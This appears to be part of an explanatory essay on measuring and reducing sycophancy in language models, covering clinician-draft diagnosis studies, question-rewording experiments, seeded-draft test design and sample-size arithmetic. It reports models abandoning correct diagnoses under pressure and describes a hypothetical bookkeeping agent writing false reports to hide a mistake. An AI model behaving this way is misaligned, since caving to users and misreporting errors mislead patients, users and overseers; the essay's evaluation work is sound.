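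A plain average can also make the answer worse. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a 2026 tournament on the prospects of new ventures, combined the best human judge with the best model, and the pair did worse than the model alone. The variance rule from the first section explains how this can happen. If the errors are independent, an equal-weight average has an error variance of (M + U) / 4, so it beats the better party only if the other's variance is less than three times as large. If the errors correlate at 0.5, the limit falls to about 1.7 times. Users who have no record of their own and the model's past accuracy can't tell whether averaging would help.

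### A doctor's draft

Many drafts, such as diagnoses, aren't numbers and can't be averaged. Getting the model's answer separately is still useful, because the user's guess hasn't influenced it. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested this with 61 published hospital cases and 21 configurations of eight models, running each case 20 times per condition. The models listed possible diagnoses either alone or after reading a clinician's list and suggested next steps.

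When the clinician's draft list contained the right diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often on average than they did without the draft. When the draft lacked it, they included it 5.4 points less often on average, and GPT-4o included it 29.8 points less often. Based on these averages, showing the models the draft makes them more likely to include the right diagnosis overall if more than about one draft in five contains it.

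I think that sum makes showing the model a clinician's list of diagnoses look more useful than it is. Clinicians learn little when the model repeats a correct diagnosis they already listed. They depend on the model when they have missed the diagnosis, but that is when seeing their list makes its answer worse. If the purpose is to catch missed diagnoses, the model should answer before it sees the list.

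For models that conform easily, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's answer before showing it the draft, but this protects only the first answer. In a later stage, after GPT-4o had chosen the right diagnosis, a clinician argued for a plausible wrong one, and the model switched in 97 per cent of runs. Claude's T-shirt prices also moved further when the suggestion came after its own answer. The user should therefore save the first answer to compare with the draft, and treat any revised answer as a reply to the draft.

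Doctors who have to show their reasoning can still say how sure they are. Adding a sentence that began "I am not confident in my reasoning" recovered the diagnoses that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had missed because of bad drafts, and didn't reduce the benefit of good drafts. Another safeguard was to keep only the next steps that the model recommended in more than half of its 20 runs. With this filter, models repeated 5.3 per cent of the clinician's most dangerous suggestions, those that could lead to death, down from 32.1 per cent. The filter kept about 73 per cent of the helpful steps.

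We know less about which order is best for the doctor. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which doctors used an AI for either a first or a second opinion. In both cases, doctors did better than with conventional resources, but they did not reliably beat the AI alone.

### Asking instead of telling

A user who doesn't want to run separate sessions might phrase the draft as a question. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute in *Ask Don't Tell*. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable topics, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and reworded each in ten ways. Two were plain statements, one for and one against. The other eight expressed a belief ("I believe that…") or a conviction ("I am convinced that…"), for or against, held by either "I" or "the user".

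GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each of the 440 prompts ten times. Two grader models scored every reply from 0 to 3 on five signs of sycophancy, including flattery and excessive agreement, for a total between 0 and 15. Replies to questions scored close to zero, and replies to the other wordings scored 24 percentage points higher. Prompts worded as convictions drew the most sycophancy and plain statements the least. Prompts that used "I" drew more than those that used "the user".

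The researchers then had a model rewrite the user's statement as a question before answering it. The table shows how much each method reduced the odds of a higher sycophancy score, calculated from the coefficients in the paper:

| Method | Odds of a higher score divided by |
|---|---|
| Telling the model to answer "without being sycophantic" | 1.9 |
| The same model rewrites the statement, then answers | 2.6 |
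| Another model rewrites it, and the answering model sees only the question | 5.4 |

The most effective method hides the user's statement from the answering model. The UK AI Security Institute's summary of *Ask Don't Tell* advises developers to add a rewriting instruction, and users to ask whether something is true instead of saying they believe it.

These results are about tone more than accuracy. The topics had no right answers, so the experiment can't show that the rewritten prompts led to better answers. Some of the reduction also comes from the measure itself, because a model has little to agree with when the user hasn't expressed a view. Every conversation was a single exchange, a model wrote all the prompts, and two of the tested models also graded the replies. Most replies in every condition scored low, with a median of 1 out of 15.

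A draft answer phrased as a question can also anchor the model. When Arvin's simulated students asked "Is it distance decay?", the smallest model often switched to the option they had named. A user can leave out their own estimate by asking "How long will the move take?" instead of "Will the move take four days?"

A question also helps little if the user has already taken a side. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models to answer yes or no about everyday choices, such as a name for a cat. Putting "I've settled on Luna" before "Is it the better choice?" raised agreement by an average of 24 points, with increases in 105 of the models. Less intuitively, "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" drew more agreement than the same sentence with "right?" in 103 models, by an average of 27 points.

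That seems to contradict the findings that models are most sycophantic when users express conviction and that admitting doubt protects a diagnosis. Part of the explanation is that a model can say yes to "maybe?" for both names, since either might be better. But I wouldn't advise users to rely on sounding tentative or sure, because the effect depends too much on the exact wording.

### What a model's agreement is worth

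Suppose a user's drafts are right 70 per cent of the time, and a model endorses 95 per cent of the right ones. The value of its agreement depends on how many of the wrong ones it also endorses. Out of 1,000 drafts, 700 are right and 300 are wrong:

| Share of wrong drafts endorsed | Right drafts endorsed | Wrong drafts endorsed | Chance that an endorsed draft is right | Chance that a rejected draft is right |
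|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 665 | 225 | 665 / 890 = 75% | 35 / 110 = 32% |
| 10% | 665 | 30 | 665 / 695 = 96% | 35 / 305 = 11% |

Agreement from the model that endorses 75 per cent of wrong drafts raises the user's confidence only from 70 to 75 per cent. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the odds that the draft is right by 95/75, or 1.27, while agreement from the more selective model multiplies them by 9.5. The agreeable model's objections are much more informative than its approval, because it rarely objects and is usually right when it does.

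Real models can be as undiscriminating as the one in the first row. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback that models had written on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. The judges typically accepted over 96 per cent of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25 per cent of the invalid feedback. Nobody was pressing them to agree, so they seem to have missed the faults in the feedback rather than deferred to anyone, though the result is the same for a person relying on the judge.

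About 92.5 per cent of the feedback was valid before any judging. If a judge accepts 96 per cent of valid feedback and rejects 25 per cent of invalid feedback, about 94 per cent of what it accepts will be valid, which is only a small improvement. The judge would be right about 91 per cent of the time overall, less often than if it accepted everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5 per cent of the invalid feedback but accepted only 83.8 per cent of the valid feedback. Its overall accuracy was therefore lower, but nearly 96 per cent of the feedback it accepted was valid.

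Asking more judges helped less than one might expect because they tended to miss the same faults. A majority vote of all 14 rejected only 19.2 per cent of the invalid feedback. Letting any four judges veto an item raised the share to 30.9 per cent.

### A seeded-draft test

To find out what a model's agreement is worth on their own tasks, users have to measure how it treats right and wrong drafts. Suppose a school wants a model to check students' chemistry answers. It could run a seeded-draft test as follows:

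1. **Collect control answers.** Choose questions with known answers and collect several control answers to each.
2. **Pair the drafts.** For each question, find one right and one wrong student answer of similar length, style and detail. Show them to the model in separate runs.
3. **Vary the source and the timing.** Attribute the same answer to a student, a teacher or a textbook, and present it before or after the model's first answer. Change one of these at a time.
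4. **Score the difference.** Subtract the adoption rate for wrong drafts from the adoption rate for right ones, and compare the result with the same difference in the control runs.

The repeated runs in the first step matter because models often give in less than half the time. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, sampled 20 replies per question in each condition. A model that gives in 20 per cent of the time still keeps its answer in its most likely reply, so a tester who looks only at that reply would miss the problem.

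Their paper also shows how easily the third step can go wrong. An earlier benchmark, SycEval, reported that models gave in more often to objections made before their first answer than to objections made after it. But in its two mildest versions, only the early objection named an alternative answer. Gupta and colleagues added a late objection that also named one. Naming an answer raised the share of replies that followed the user by 14 to 49 points. When both objections named one, the effect of timing reversed in three of five comparisons, all with small open models.

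Even the placement of an instruction on how to format the answer can affect how often a model gives in to an objection. On the same 36 questions, moving the instruction from the objection to the original question raised one model's rate of giving in by 19 points and lowered another's by 8. The wording of the instruction also differed slightly between the two placements, which may explain some of the change.

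The control prompt needs the same care. Parikh measured the effect of "right?" against three neutral questions. It lowered agreement by 7 points compared with "Is Luna the better choice?" (to which models said yes 48 per cent of the time), by 1 point compared with the same question with both names listed (31 per cent), and by 17 points compared with "Should I go with Luna?" (71 per cent). A tester who used only one of these questions could report that models strongly resist leading questions or that they hardly react to them, depending on which one.

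### Why the test needs right drafts

Three imaginary models know the same amount of chemistry. Without a draft, each gives the right answer in 60 per cent of runs and the particular wrong answer in 15 per cent, so the control score is 45.

| Model | Adopts right drafts | Adopts wrong drafts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores every draft | 60% | 15% | 45 |
| Adopts every draft | 100% | 100% | 0 |
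| Checks each draft | 90% | 20% | 70 |

A test that used only wrong drafts would give first place to a model that ignores every draft, even though its students would gain nothing from being right. Ranking models by the difference between the two rates gives first place to a model that checks drafts. If that difference is below the control score, drafts make the model worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

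In the diagnosis experiment, GPT-5 with no extra reasoning accepted a clinician's correction in 86.4 per cent of the runs in which it had been wrong, and gave up its diagnosis in 45.7 per cent of those in which it had been right. With the most reasoning, the two rates fell to about 26 and 6 per cent. The difference between them halved, from 41 points to 20, yet a test that used only wrong drafts would make reasoning look like a great improvement. The comparison isn't perfect, because the cases that a model still gets wrong after long reasoning may be the ones where it is hardest to persuade.

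Remedies for sycophancy also need to be checked for overcorrection. *SWAY* (2026) reports a prompting method that brought sycophancy close to zero in most models. But Claude Haiku already leaned against users' views, with a score of −0.081, and the method pushed it further, to −0.374. This change would look like progress if any reduction in agreement were scored as an improvement.

The school should still report both adoption rates next to the score. A model that adopts 95 per cent of right drafts and 75 per cent of wrong ones scores 20, and so does a model that adopts 25 and 5 per cent. If 70 per cent of students' answers are right, an answer that the first model agrees with has a 75 per cent chance of being right, compared with 92 per cent for the second. But when the second model doesn't agree, the student learns very little about whether the answer is right.

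Some of the drafts should also include reasons or evidence that the model can check. But a tester who backs a wrong draft with convincing false evidence shouldn't count it as a failure every time the model adopts the draft's answer, because some of those updates are warranted under Shapira and colleagues' standard.

### How many runs the test needs

Small tests can easily miss differences that matter. Suppose a model adopts wrong drafts from students in 10 per cent of runs and wrong drafts from teachers in 20 per cent. The usual formula for the number of runs in each condition is

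n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. With p₁ = 0.1 and p₂ = 0.2, this is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 runs in each condition. With only 50 runs in each, the test would detect the difference about three times in ten. Telling 10 per cent from 15 would take about 680.

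The formula assumes that runs are independent, but runs of the same question are correlated. If a wrong answer is plausible, the model will probably adopt it in many of that question's runs. With 10 questions, 20 runs each and a within-question correlation of 0.3, the 200 runs carry about as much information as 200 / (1 + 19 × 0.3), or 30, independent ones. For a fixed budget, more questions are therefore usually better than more repeats. Comparing conditions question by question, as Gupta and colleagues did, also removes some of the noise caused by differences in difficulty.

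Comparing the scores of two models takes even more runs. Each score is a difference between two rates, so the comparison includes the chance variation of four rates instead of two. If the four vary by similar amounts, the school needs about twice as many runs in each condition to detect a difference of the same size.

### When a model continues an auditor's text

Auditors sometimes use another kind of draft, in which they write the beginning of a model's own output and let the model continue. Suppose a company wants to know whether its bookkeeping agent would hide a mistake. An auditor starts the agent's report with "The totals don't match, but I'll say that they do", and the agent then writes a false report in 60 per cent of runs.

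That figure is the probability of a false report given that opening, but the company asked a broader question. The model might almost never write such an opening itself. If it did so in one run out of 10,000, this route would lead to a false report in 0.6 × 1/10,000 of runs, or 6 in 100,000. A model trained to continue text also tends to keep to what is already there, as CodeGen-2B did with faulty code, and the opening already contains the decision that the auditor wanted to observe.

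To learn what the agent does unprompted, the auditor has to give it the full task, with mismatched totals, without supplying an opening, and count the false reports. Even if none of 200 runs contains a false report, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5 per cent.

An opening written by the auditor is better evidence of how the agent continues from a bad start, which matters when an agent takes over work from a person or another agent. To test this, the auditor should also write a matching honest opening, such as "The totals don't match, so I'll report it". If the model continues both openings equally readily, the 60 per cent mostly measures how closely it follows the text it is given.
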